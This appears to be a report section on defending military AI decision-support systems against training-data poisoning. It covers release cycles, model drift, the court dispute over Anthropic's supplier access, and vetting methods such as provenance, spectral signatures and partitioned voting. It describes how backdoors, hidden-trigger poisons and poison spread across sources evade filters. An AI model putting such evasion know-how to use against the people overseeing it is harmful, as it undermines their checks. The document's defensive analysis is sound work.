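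Taken literally, Biba's strict policy would prevent a model from ever learning from operations, because it never lets data move from a lower level of trust to a higher one. Quarantine is a deliberate exception. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson proposed an integrity model that includes such a step, in which a certified procedure either turns unverified input into trusted data or rejects it, so quarantine is only as reliable as that procedure.

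The two sets of rules also restrict data flowing in opposite directions. An armed force that worries mainly about leaks will guard the data leaving its classified network and may be less careful about incoming data, which are the threat to integrity. A one-way link into the network can prevent all leaks through it and still let poisoned data in.

### Aircraft and medical devices

Aviation regulators have taken a similar approach for reasons that have little to do with deliberate attacks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept papers on machine learning, published in 2021 and 2024, limited their guidance to models that developers train in advance and freeze at the time of approval, leaving out systems that learn in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which changes.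 Regulators approve software based on evidence about a particular version, and that evidence no longer applies if the software changes itself.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started from much the same position. Its 2019 discussion paper described a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. The medical AI the FDA had cleared by then was typically locked. But the FDA recognised that software could improve as it was used on more patients, and that requiring a full new application for each improvement would discourage manufacturers from improving their software.

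Congress authorised a compromise in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on it for AI devices in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effect they could have. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. An armed force could similarly agree the tests for a new version before anyone trains it, so that commanders in a hurry couldn't lower the standard later.

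Both comparisons are inexact because aviation and medical regulators mainly need to know that a model still works as it did in testing, while a military also has to assume that somebody is trying to influence the data for the next version. A plan agreed in advance would therefore have to cover where the data came from as well as how the finished model performs.

### Can a supplier alter a model in service?

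Freezing a model should protect it from later interference by its supplier as much as by an enemy. The Pentagon disputed this in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The litigation produced unusually detailed public evidence of how a commercial model runs on military systems.

In March the government told a California court that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "before or during ongoing warfighting operations", according to Dawn's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says*. S&P Global reported that at a hearing that month, government lawyers conceded they had no evidence that Anthropic could update its model on Pentagon systems without the department's consent, but said an audit was under way. In April Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch"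 and could not see how the military used a deployed model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic's role was limited to supplying the model, either to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Once deployed, the model is static. Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The military version includes a safeguard that records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the safeguard can't change the model's behaviour.

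Anthropic also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one completely. Before each replacement, cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its responses with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. This process is close to the release review described above.

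Most of these details come from a sworn statement by Anthropic's own head of public sector business. The statement is more credible because the government had strong reason to contradict it and did not, but no independent inspection of the systems is public.

The government then changed its argument. In his declaration of 17 March, Michael had warned of interference during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and that the threat was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliberately corrupt a future version of Claude. Lin found no reasonable basis for suspecting that it would. She also noted that many technology suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier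 than any other opaque AI model.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, under a separate law from 2018. It voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), published on a little-known website, quotes the opinion at length. According to this account, the majority answered on the kill switch that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

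The majority also held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought it covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The two courts disagreed more about the law than about the technology. Their accounts both fit a supplier that can't access a model in service but can influence the next one. Freezing therefore limits the supplier, like an outside poisoner, to acting through the release of a new version. Lin observed that the government's file did not explain why testing before deployment would fail to reveal hidden biases. One possible reason is that poisoned models can score normally on ordinary tests, as they did in the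 backdoor experiments. But that reason applies equally to the companies whose models replaced Claude.

These findings also apply only to models that run on systems the military or its contractors control. The ordinary commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene during use, and in 2025 it refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped resolve the problem. An armed force that holds the weights on its own machines can confirm they have not changed by computing their hash each morning, but if it uses the model over the supplier's network, it has to rely on the supplier's assurance.

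## What does a frozen model leave exposed, and what does freezing cost?

A hash check can't reveal poison that a model learned before its release, and freezing keeps that poison in place.

### The same weights at every site

Suppose a hundred headquarters use the same AI-DSS. If each copy kept learning from its own local reports, the copies would diverge, and an adversary who poisoned the feeds at one headquarters would mostly harm that one. With a frozen model, all hundred run identical weights, so any backdoor that got past the release review is present at every site and can be activated by the same trigger.

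An officer who doubts a target list commonly checks it by asking a second headquarters to run the same imagery. If both headquarters use the same frozen model, the second will miss any launcher the first one missed, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A useful second opinion has to come from a model with different training data or from a person who looks at the photograph.

Identical copies are easier to repair because one clean replacement fixes them all, but somebody has to find the fault first. Hershkovitz advises the people responsible for military and intelligence systems to assume that some poisoning will happen and to prepare procedures for working with advice they can't fully trust.

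### The next update

Freezing the weights does nothing for the retrieval store, where a handful of forged documents can decide an answer. It also protects the weights only until the next version, when new data reach them again. Suppose that vetting and the release review together keep poison out of 98 per cent of releases. Over n releases,

chance that poison gets in at least once = 1 − 0.98^n

With four releases a year the chance is about 8 per cent, and with weekly releases about 65 per cent. This comparison somewhat overstates the risk of weekly releases, since each would contain less new data and reviewers might check it more easily. But developers often train a new version from the previous one, or on a dataset that keeps growing, so hostile examples from several batches can add up to a working backdoor even if no single batch contained enough.

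### A target that holds still

A long release cycle slows an adversary's experiments with poisoned data, but it makes the finished model easier to fool. An adversary looking for a paint pattern that hides a launcher can try one pattern after another, and any that works will keep working until the next release. If the search takes 20 days, the adversary can use the pattern for up to 70 days of a 90-day cycle, or up to 10 days of a 30-day cycle.

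The search is quickest when the adversary has a copy of the model, which it could take from a captured drone. Ukrainian manufacturers encrypt their drones' software partly for this reason, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 Washington think-tank study based on dozens of interviews. The other side can copy the hardware within weeks, but encryption makes the software much harder to reproduce. An AI-DSS on a classified network is harder to capture, so an adversary would have to learn from its effects, such as which decoys draw fire.

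Frequent releases only partly solve the problem. A pattern that fools one version may well fool the next, because both learned from much the same pictures.

### How quickly do models go out of date?

A frozen model can't correct for drift, the loss of accuracy as the world changes. In Ukraine, technology at the front changes every few months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, and the people who build target-recognition software have had to keep up.

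CSIS describes an early case from Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when volunteers who later joined the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's Avengers team trained models to recognise Russian vehicles in footage from fixed roadside cameras. Russian forces then withdrew from the north and stopped moving freely along those roads. The models may have recognised vehicles as well as before, but few vehicles now passed the cameras. The team turned to drone footage, in which the angle, resolution and object size varied, and had to build new datasets for it.

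Other changes are deliberate. Both armies set up inflatable tanks and false artillery positions and keep improving their camouflage, so Ukrainian engineers often retrain their recognition models on recent combat data.

The clearest figure for the delay in updating a model comes from Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies low-flying drones and missiles by their sound and covers about 20,000 square kilometres. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to train the model, and then updates every station remotely. During that week, the network may misidentify the new drone or miss it.

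Zvook also shows how fast retraining could help a poisoner. If Russia flew a new drone type with a modified exhaust during the week of recording and then removed the modification, the model would have learned the wrong sound, and the remote update would have spread the mistake to every station. CSIS does not report that anyone has tried this.

Ukraine's fast retraining relies on people to collect the new data, retrain the model and send out a new version. Drones with machine learning can't adapt to battlefield conditions without human intelligence and fine-tuning, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Ukraine's experience therefore supports short intervals between frozen versions, but it provides little evidence for continuous learning, in which a model updates its own weights in the field.

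Two Ukrainian practices make short intervals easier. One is to train many small models, each for a particular kind of footage, because engineers can retrain and test them faster than one large model. The other is to share data. More than 100 companies train models through the government's Brave1 Dataroom, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The Dataroom's collections show aerial targets in different weather, at different times of day and through different sensors. A model trained on snowy scenes is less likely to fail at the first snowfall. However, one poisoned batch in a shared collection could reach many companies' models at once.

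The US Navy was slower at first to update its models. In the Reuters report *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, Stone (2026) describes the models that help its underwater drones recognise mines. Teaching the models a new type of mine could take up to six months, and the software company Domino Data Lab says it has cut this to days. Its chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, said drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week, instead of the year it would once have taken. In April 2026 the Navy gave the company a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand the work.

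Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026) claims that retraining has fallen from 12 months to 6 days, and deployment to the drones from 6 months to 6 days. These are a vendor's figures, and a Navy spokesman was not immediately able to comment when Reuters asked. The explanation is plausible: the Navy used to update the software only when it serviced the hardware, so a finished model had to wait until the drone surfaced for maintenance. Nobody was therefore checking anything during much of the time saved. Neither Domino nor Reuters states how much of the new cycle goes to vetting data.

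None of these examples shows how much accuracy a model loses for each week without retraining, which is the number a planner would most want.

### How long should a model stay frozen?

Even without that number, a simple calculation shows the tradeoff between drift and vetting. Suppose a new version starts with no loss from drift, and the daily loss then grows by d each day. After T days the daily loss is dT, so the average over the cycle is dT/2. Vetting and testing a release adds a loss of c, or c/T a day over the cycle.

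average daily cost = dT/2 + c/T

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest where the slope with respect to T is zero:

d/2 − c/T² = 0, so T = √(2c/d)

Businesses have long used the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock. If c is 45 and d is 0.1, measured in hours of analysts' work, the best interval is √900, or 30 days.

| Days between releases | Average daily loss from drift | Daily cost of vetting | Total |
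|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.35 | 6.43 | 6.78 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 3.75 |
| 30 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 60 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 90 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is useful. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the cost by only a quarter, so a planner who has to guess at d can guess badly and still get a tolerable result. The best interval also shrinks less than proportionally as the enemy adapts faster. If the enemy adapts four times as fast, d becomes 0.4 and the best interval only halves, from 30 days to 15.

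The formula leaves out a lot, most importantly the risk of poisoning. Suppose each release has a 1 per cent chance of letting in poison that would do harm equivalent to 13,500 hours of work. The expected harm is 135 hours per release, which raises c from 45 to 180 and the best interval from 30 days to 60. Nobody knows the real chance or the real harm, and the harm from a missed launcher is hard to express in hours of work.

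Leaving this risk out also makes careless vetting look efficient. If a military cut the cost of vetting by three-quarters, the original formula would give a best release interval of 15 days and a total cost half as high. But if the lighter checks raised the chance of letting in poison from 1 to 3 per cent, the expected harm per release would rise by 270, against a saving of about 34. Cutting c by removing idle time, as Domino says it did, is a real gain, but cutting it by checking less may not be.

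The formula also omits the delay caused by quarantine. If developers use only data that have waited 30 days, a new version is already 30 days out of date when it is released. This adds 30 × 0.1 = 3 to the average daily cost, doubling it from 3 to 6. The best release interval is still 30 days, because the delay adds the same amount however often developers release.

Finally, drift in war is rarely steady. A model may lose no accuracy for weeks and then fail on the day a new type of mine appears. An enemy who knows the model's release dates could also introduce new camouflage just after a release, to get the longest use from it before the next one.

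### The pressure for speed

US policy in 2026 strongly favours short intervals. The main document is the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, issued on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth tells his senior staff that "speed wins" and that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old". He orders its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable "within 30 days of public release", and makes this a primary criterion for buying models.

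The 30 days start when a company publishes a model, so they limit how long the military has to examine it. In that time, evaluators would have to test the model, approve it for classified networks and connect it to existing software. A new commercial model may also have been trained on new web text that no military reviewer has seen. The 30-day limit doesn't set how often the military should retrain models on its own data.

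Hegseth also wants to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, testing, certification and several other processes, which could mean testing faster or testing less. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, which could include some of the department's own testing rules. The strategy has classified annexes, but its public text does not mention data poisoning. The public text discusses risk in general terms and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its operators intend.

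The Navy followed in July with its own strategy, signed by acting secretary Hung Cao. Its primary measure of performance is "Mean Time to Effect", according to GovCIO Media's *Navy CTO*. The Decoder explains this as the time between the Navy capturing new data and those data producing a military response or adaptation. According to Domino, the goal is to make that time shorter than any adversary's.

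A forged report that changes a tactic within an hour would improve this measure as much as a true one, and every day that data spend in quarantine would worsen it. The Navy could correct for this by also tracking how often it withdraws a release or document, and how long it takes to notice that one needs withdrawing.

Two other parts of the strategy affect who would do the checking. The US Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) states that the service will push decisions about risk "to the lowest level". A local commander knows best how urgently a unit needs a new model, but would have difficulty noticing that the same odd report has turned up at other bases. Cao also ordered that an AI War Council be created by the end of December 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). The council will approve in advance how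 the rules for deploying AI and sharing data can change in wartime. It could use that power to decide which checks wartime releases must still undergo.

### The case for speed

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) sums up the thinking behind the January strategy as "the side that learns and fields the fastest wins". This view has merit, because drift is certain when armies change their equipment in every war, while poisoning is a possibility that nobody has publicly confirmed in a military AI system. A mine-hunting model trained without pictures of Iranian mines can miss one and get a crew killed, even if every picture it learned from was genuine.

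The strike on the school in Minab has been linked to an outdated database entry that nobody had corrected for years. Retraining a model more often would not have fixed that entry, so the case is a stronger argument for correcting operational data quickly than for changing weights quickly. But it also shows that leaving a system as it is can be as dangerous as a bad update.

Being able to release a new model quickly is also a defence against poisoning. If investigators find a backdoor, a force that can train, test and distribute a clean version in six days is exposed for much less time than one that needs six months. This supports having a fast process available, but not using it every week on data that nobody has had time to examine.

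The weak point in the case is the certainty it assumes about the size of the risks. Hegseth's comparison may be right for a portal that drafts supply plans but wrong for a model that proposes targets, and one rule for the whole department would treat them the same. The absence of confirmed attacks is also weak evidence, because the military might keep such attacks secret.

### Middle courses

A military can keep most of the benefit of freezing while responding faster. The simplest way is to retrain on a schedule and allow an emergency release when something important changes, such as the arrival of a new drone. This requires monitoring the model's performance in use, as Domino's software does for the Navy's mine-hunting models. An adversary that learns what prompts an emergency release could abruptly change its camouflage to force one, hoping that hurried reviewers would let through data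 they would normally question. Emergency releases should therefore use as little new data as possible, from sources the military controls.

Another option is to run a new version alongside the old one, which engineers call a shadow deployment. The software sends every input to both models, but staff see only the old model's answers. If the system processes 10,000 images a day and the two versions disagree on 1 per cent of them, analysts can review those 100 images to see what the update changed under real conditions. The method won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appears during the trial, or one that both versions share. It also needs roughly twice the computing power, which is easier to find in a data centre than on a small drone.

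Releasing to a few sites first limits the damage that a bad version can do. Suppose five of a hundred headquarters use the new version for two weeks, and each processes 100 images a day, for a total of 7,000. If a trigger occurs by chance in one image out of 10,000, the probability that it appears at least once during the trial is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^7,000 ≈ 50 per cent

Somebody would still have to notice the error. An adversary who controls the trigger can also wait to use it until every site has the new version. Staged release therefore works best against ordinary faults and general degradation, and is weak against a patient adversary with a backdoor. Keeping a few sites on the previous version for the whole cycle would help more, because the other sites would have a different model to compare with.

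The Navy wants to run language models on ships even when an enemy has cut communications, according to The Decoder. A ship that was cut off couldn't receive an urgent replacement for a faulty model, so it would need to carry the previous version, and its crew would need to know when to switch back. If the ship lost contact for two months, its model would also be two months older than the fleet's.

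Sometimes the better response to drift is to restrict what the model is used for. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their staff may use a decision-support system, and that units go through regular certification. A model that has become unreliable on camouflaged vehicles may still be able to count trucks on an open road. A commander can order staff to use it only for that task, and the order can be given the same day.

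Much of the new information a language model needs can go into a versioned retrieval store instead of the weights. The software saves every addition, edit and deletion as a new numbered version of the store and records which documents each answer used. If an administrator learns that a document added on day 12 was forged, the software can list the answers that used it, and staff can ask those questions again without it. Withdrawing that one document is better than restoring the store to day 11, which would also discard every genuine report added since. The software can also mark unchecked documents, so that a planner sees when an answer relies on one.

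This would let the Navy shorten its Mean Time to Effect without retraining, because a report could reach a planner within minutes while a copy of it stayed in quarantine. It works for a language model, which can read a description of a new mine and use it immediately. A model that recognises mines in sonar images can't learn from a written description, so developers have to retrain it on new images.

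## How can data be vetted and suspect sources kept apart before training?

In the earlier example of a 90-day release cycle, 900,000 reports built up in quarantine, 1,800 of them written by an adversary. Reviewers can't read them all closely, but they can trace each report's origin, compare it with other evidence and run software that looks for unusual examples. Developers can also train the model in a way that limits the influence of any source they wrongly trusted.

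### What a signature proves

Vetting starts with provenance, the record of where data came from and who has handled or changed them. In its May 2025 guidance, written with CISA and other partners, the NSA advises organisations to use authoritative sources where possible and to log the path data take through a system. For a report that a bridge can carry only 20 tonnes, the log would record the agency that obtained it, the date, the translator and anyone who later edited it. Whoever creates the original should sign it, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision.

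An intruder who can replace both a file and its stored hash will go unnoticed. Signing the file prevents this, because the intruder can't forge a signature without the signer's secret key.

Cryptographic checks such as digital signatures can't show that a report is true. If an informant invents a bridge's capacity and an intelligence officer signs the report on receipt, the signature will remain valid even though the capacity is wrong. The NSA makes the same point about content credentials, which are signed records of a photograph's or video's origin and edits. Hershkovitz writes that cryptographic checks give a certainty about tampering that statistical methods can't, but that they depend on a trustworthy source.

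Signatures still expose anyone who alters a report in storage and stop one supplier from posing as another. If analysts later discover that a source was hostile, they can use the log to find everything that source contributed. The main difficulty is scale, since tracking every item through a large system generates an enormous number of records. Older archives may have no usable records, and a strict rule would exclude them, losing whatever a model could learn from them.

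The NSA suggests requiring outside suppliers of data and models to certify formally that their products contain no *known* compromised data. A supplier that had never looked for any could honestly sign such a certificate, so it is more useful to ask how the supplier filters its data and to see test results, which the NSA also recommends.

### Checking labels and claims

Reviewers can audit labels by drawing a random sample and examining the original images. The chance of finding at least one false label is

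1 − (1 − s)^n

where s is the false share and n is the number of labels they check. If 0.2 per cent of the labels are false, as in the quarantined batch, they need to check about 1,500 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. But suppose all 1,800 false items came from a source that supplied 9,000. Then 20 per cent of that source's items are false, and checking 14 of them gives the same chance. It is therefore better to sample each source separately than to sample the batch as a whole, and good provenance records make this possible.

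A pattern of errors is better evidence of poisoning than a single false label, which could be an honest mistake. Labellers who struggle to tell launchers from lorries will probably mislabel each as the other, whereas an adversary who wants to hide launchers will only mislabel launchers as lorries.

A label audit won't catch a false claim in a genuine-looking report, so reviewers also need to compare reports with other evidence. For data from the web, the NSA suggests trusting a captioned picture only if it appears on many websites, because an attacker would then have to poison many of them. This check is weakened by websites copying one another, as many did with the Chinese state media text that Waight and colleagues traced.

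The same problem affects military sensors. Suppose an adversary has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting the position that each of two feeds gives for a ship. If the feeds are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.25 per cent. If both repeat the ship's own broadcast, the chance is still 5 per cent, and their agreement doesn't confirm the position. Radar would provide an independent check. A thermal camera might expose an inflatable launcher that looks real in a photograph, unless the adversary has put a heater inside.

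Some poison would pass every such check. In the earlier example of fuel lorries under striped tarpaulins, the photographs are genuine, the labels are correct and readings from every sensor would match the labels. To catch the poison, a reviewer would have to notice that nearly all the striped lorries come from a few places. Software that examines the whole collection can find that pattern more easily.

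### Looking for examples that stand apart

Two well-known filters train a trial model on the suspect data and then examine the features that the model computes for each example.

Chen and colleagues proposed activation clustering in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). A backdoored model might label two pictures "lorry" for different reasons, one because it shows a lorry and the other because it shows a launcher with tape on its roof. This difference should appear in the activations of the model's last layer before the output. The method takes all the examples with the same label, reduces each one's activations to a few numbers, and sorts the examples into two clusters. Reviewers then check for signs of poison, such as an unusually small cluster.

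*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the algorithm always produces two clusters, even when the data are clean. A small cluster might contain taped launchers, or it might contain lorries in snow, and deleting the lorries would make the model worse in winter. The survey also notes that poisoned and clean examples don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel.

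Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry introduced in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), give each example a score instead. For each label, the software averages the features of all the examples and subtracts that average from each one. It then finds the direction, v, in which the results vary most, and calculates

score = (distance of the example from the average, measured along v)²

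Suppose a collection labelled "lorry" has 95 real lorries at about 0 along v and five taped launchers at about 10. The average is 0.5, so each lorry scores 0.25 and each launcher about 90. Developers remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain the network. In the original experiments, this often removed all the poisoned examples, and the retrained network's misclassification rate on pictures with the trigger was within 1 percentage point of a clean network's.

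Those results depended on poisoned examples standing apart from the rest. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images designed to resemble genuine examples of the class they join. The researchers made the filter's task easier by specifying which class they had poisoned. That class had 800 images, of which 100 were poisoned, and they set the filter to flag 135. For most of the class pairs they tested, the filter found no poisoned images, and in the best case it found about half.

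Researchers have since applied spectral signatures to models that process computer code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), attacks on these models succeeded every time with only 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, so a filter that misses a small share of the poisoned data may not stop an attack.

Clarke and colleagues found that training a trial model on suspect data alone may not reveal a backdoor. Developers should therefore train the trial model on a mixture of suspect and trusted data, using an isolated machine, and then discard the model.

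### A test on military vehicles

Most research on these filters uses everyday pictures. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack and several defences on images of military vehicles. The team, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, built its own dataset because little military imagery is public. The dataset has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects, each a civilian car, military truck or military tank.

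The attack was a version of BadDet, a method for poisoning object detectors, which locate and label objects in images. The researchers blended a small square patch into some of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They trained two widely used detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, on the poisoned data. If the attack worked, a patch in a new image would make the detector mistake other vehicles for military trucks. An army could in principle attach such a patch to a real tank.

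The attack required poisoning a large share of the images. With 20 per cent poisoned, a level the team tried only on YOLOv10, it succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time. At 30 per cent, success ranged from 17 to 39 per cent, depending on the detector and the size of the patch. The best result, 52 per cent, required poisoning 40 per cent of the images. At that level, the detectors also did much worse on ordinary images. Their F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, fell from about 94 out of 100 to between 62 and 77.

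It isn't clear that the patch caused the errors. In many cases, the poisoned detectors labelled vehicles as military trucks about as often in clean images as in patched ones, or more often. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the false labels caused most of the damage. Whatever the cause, an army that checked some labels or ran an ordinary accuracy test would probably have noticed the problem. However, Liezenga and colleagues warn that subtler attacks on simpler image classifiers already need much less poisoned data, and that someone may adapt these attacks to object detectors.

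The team's own filter, AutoDetect, looks for the patch without using the labels. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The researchers trained the autoencoder on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well but strange patches badly. AutoDetect measures the error at each pixel, averages the errors over every square of 25 by 25 pixels, and flags the image if its highest average is high compared with those in a set of clean images.

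The researchers compared the filters by scoring each on the chance that it rates a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1. MS COCO and VOC2007 are public collections of everyday photographs.

| Filter | Military vehicles | MS COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.941 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| PAD | 0.902 | 0.633 | 0.725 |
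| PaDiM | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.555 |
| TRACE | not tested | 0.924 | 0.939 |

The TRACE figures come from an earlier paper by other researchers. Three more filters, designed to spot defects in factory products, did no better than guessing on MS COCO. Pictures of a factory part look much alike, so a defect stands out, but everyday scenes vary too much for anomalies to stand out in the same way.

AutoDetect's performance depends heavily on patch size. On MS COCO it scored 0.965 for patches of 25 by 25 pixels, but 0.527 for patches of 15 by 15. Using smaller squares raised the second figure to 0.831, though patches of 10 by 10 remained hard to find at any setting. Liezenga and colleagues question whether such small patches could poison a model. In their attack tests, the smallest patch had the highest success rate on YOLOv10 with 30 per cent of images poisoned, but this isn't strong evidence that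 small patches work, because it is unclear whether the patches had any effect.

The military dataset is small and consists mostly of ground-level views, while many military systems use aerial images. All the patches were digital, so nobody knows how well AutoDetect would find a patch photographed on a real vehicle. The researchers also didn't test whether removing the flagged images and retraining would produce a clean detector.

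Half of the images in the filter tests were poisoned, which makes a filter look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a filter catches 95 per cent of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. In a batch of 900,000 images with 1,800 poisoned, it would flag

0.95 × 1,800 + 0.05 × 898,200 = 1,710 + 44,910 = 46,620

Fewer than 4 per cent of the flagged images would be poisoned. Checking each flagged image for one minute would take 777 hours, or about 19 working weeks for one person. That is far less work than checking all 900,000, but still too much for an office that has to produce a new model in a month. The filter would also miss 90 poisoned images.

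### Judging a batch by its effect

Another approach is to measure what the suspect data do to a model. Reject-on-negative-impact, which researchers devised in 2008 to protect spam filters, trains one model with a batch and another without it. It then compares them on a trusted test set:

impact = accuracy with the batch − accuracy without the batch

Developers reject a batch if its impact is clearly negative. In the earlier threshold example, ten false civilian records moved a vehicle classifier's threshold from 6 to 6.5. Suppose a trusted test set of 1,000 vehicles has 30 military and 10 civilian vehicles with scores between 6 and 6.5. The higher threshold labels all 40 as civilian, which adds 30 errors and removes 10, so accuracy falls by 2 percentage points and developers reject the batch.

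Accuracy also varies by chance from one training run to the next, so developers need several runs of each kind. If single runs typically vary by 0.3 points, the difference between the averages of two sets of five runs typically varies by about 0.2. A fall of 2 points would be obvious, but a fall of 0.1 could easily be chance.

The method works best against poisoning that degrades the model's overall performance. It is likely to miss a backdoor, because the trusted test set probably won't contain the trigger. It can also reject good data. If the enemy has repainted its launchers, new photographs may make the model slightly worse on a test set that shows only the old paint.

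Applying the test to one report at a time is impractical. A batch of 900,000 would need at least 900,000 training runs, and a single report would rarely change the result measurably. Provenance-based filtering solves both problems by testing all the reports from each source together. With 100 sources, developers need one run on trusted data alone and 100 that each add one source. If a single source wrote all 1,800 hostile reports, developers can remove them all by rejecting that source.

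In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) summarise research by Baracaldo and colleagues that used provenance in this way and detected more poisoned data than existing defences. Kure and colleagues caution that the method depends on thorough records, which may not exist, and that Baracaldo and colleagues did not evaluate it on large datasets.

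An adversary can respond by spreading its poisoned reports across many sources. If it divides 1,800 reports among 90 sources, adding the 20 from any one source may have no visible effect. Reviewers can counter this by grouping the reports by other attributes, such as translator, labelling contractor or the network they arrived through, because apparently separate sources may share one of these.

Developers can keep data from a source that fails vetting, as long as they store it apart from the training data. Liezenga and colleagues prefer to flag poisoned images and keep them, because a defender may learn from them what an opponent is trying to do. Reviewers can also later admit any of the source's reports that other evidence confirms. This matters most when the suspect source is the only one covering a particular area.

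### Separate models that vote

All of these checks will miss some poisoned data. Partitioned training limits the damage by dividing the data among many models and having them vote on each answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proved how much poisoned data such a vote can withstand.

Suppose 50 models, each trained on a different part of the data, examine a photograph. Thirty-eight answer "launcher" and 12 answer "lorry". An adversary who changes one model's vote takes a vote from "launcher" and gives it to "lorry", which narrows the gap by two. After 12 changes the vote is 26 to 24, and the answer is still "launcher". A thirteenth change would produce a tie, which a fixed rule would have to settle. In general,

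number of changed votes the answer survives = (votes for winner − votes for runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

Here t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The result holds however the adversary designs the poison, because it depends only on how many models the poison reaches.

Levine and Feizi assigned each record to a model using a number computed from the record itself, so adding or deleting a record affects only one model. Altering a record counts as two changes, because the altered version may go to a different model. For at least half of the test images of handwritten digits, the answer was guaranteed to stay the same even if more than 500 training images were added or deleted. The guarantee covered only nine such changes on a harder set of everyday pictures, which has 50,000 training images, and 20 on German traffic signs. These figures are guaranteed minimums, and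 a real attack might need far more changes.

Splitting the data by record would be a poor defence against a compromised supplier. About 36 of its 1,800 false reports would go to each of the 50 models, and the adversary might change every vote. If developers instead assign all of a supplier's data to the same model, that supplier can change only one vote, however many reports it sends. A result of 38 to 12 would then survive the corruption of any 12 models, and so of at least 12 suppliers.

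This works only if the record of who supplied what is reliable, which is a good reason to require signatures. The models must also share nothing else that an adversary could corrupt. If the same contractor labels the data for 20 of them, it can change 20 votes. If developers build all 50 by fine-tuning one commercial model, a backdoor in that model could affect every vote. The split also would not help against the striped tarpaulins, because every satellite would photograph the same lorries.

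The vote protects against backdoors as well as other poison, but only if the trigger cannot fool models trained without poisoned data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states. A paint pattern that deceives a clean model could deceive all 50 models.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from a fiftieth of the data, or 18,000 of the 900,000 reports. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi kept accuracy above 93 per cent with a version of the method designed to counter false labels, whereas an ordinary network gets over 99 per cent. The loss is likely to be larger on difficult tasks. If a model's error rate halves each time it gets ten times as much data, cutting the data to a fiftieth would raise an error rate of 4 per cent to about 13 per cent. Voting would recover only part of that loss, because the models would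 tend to make the same mistakes.

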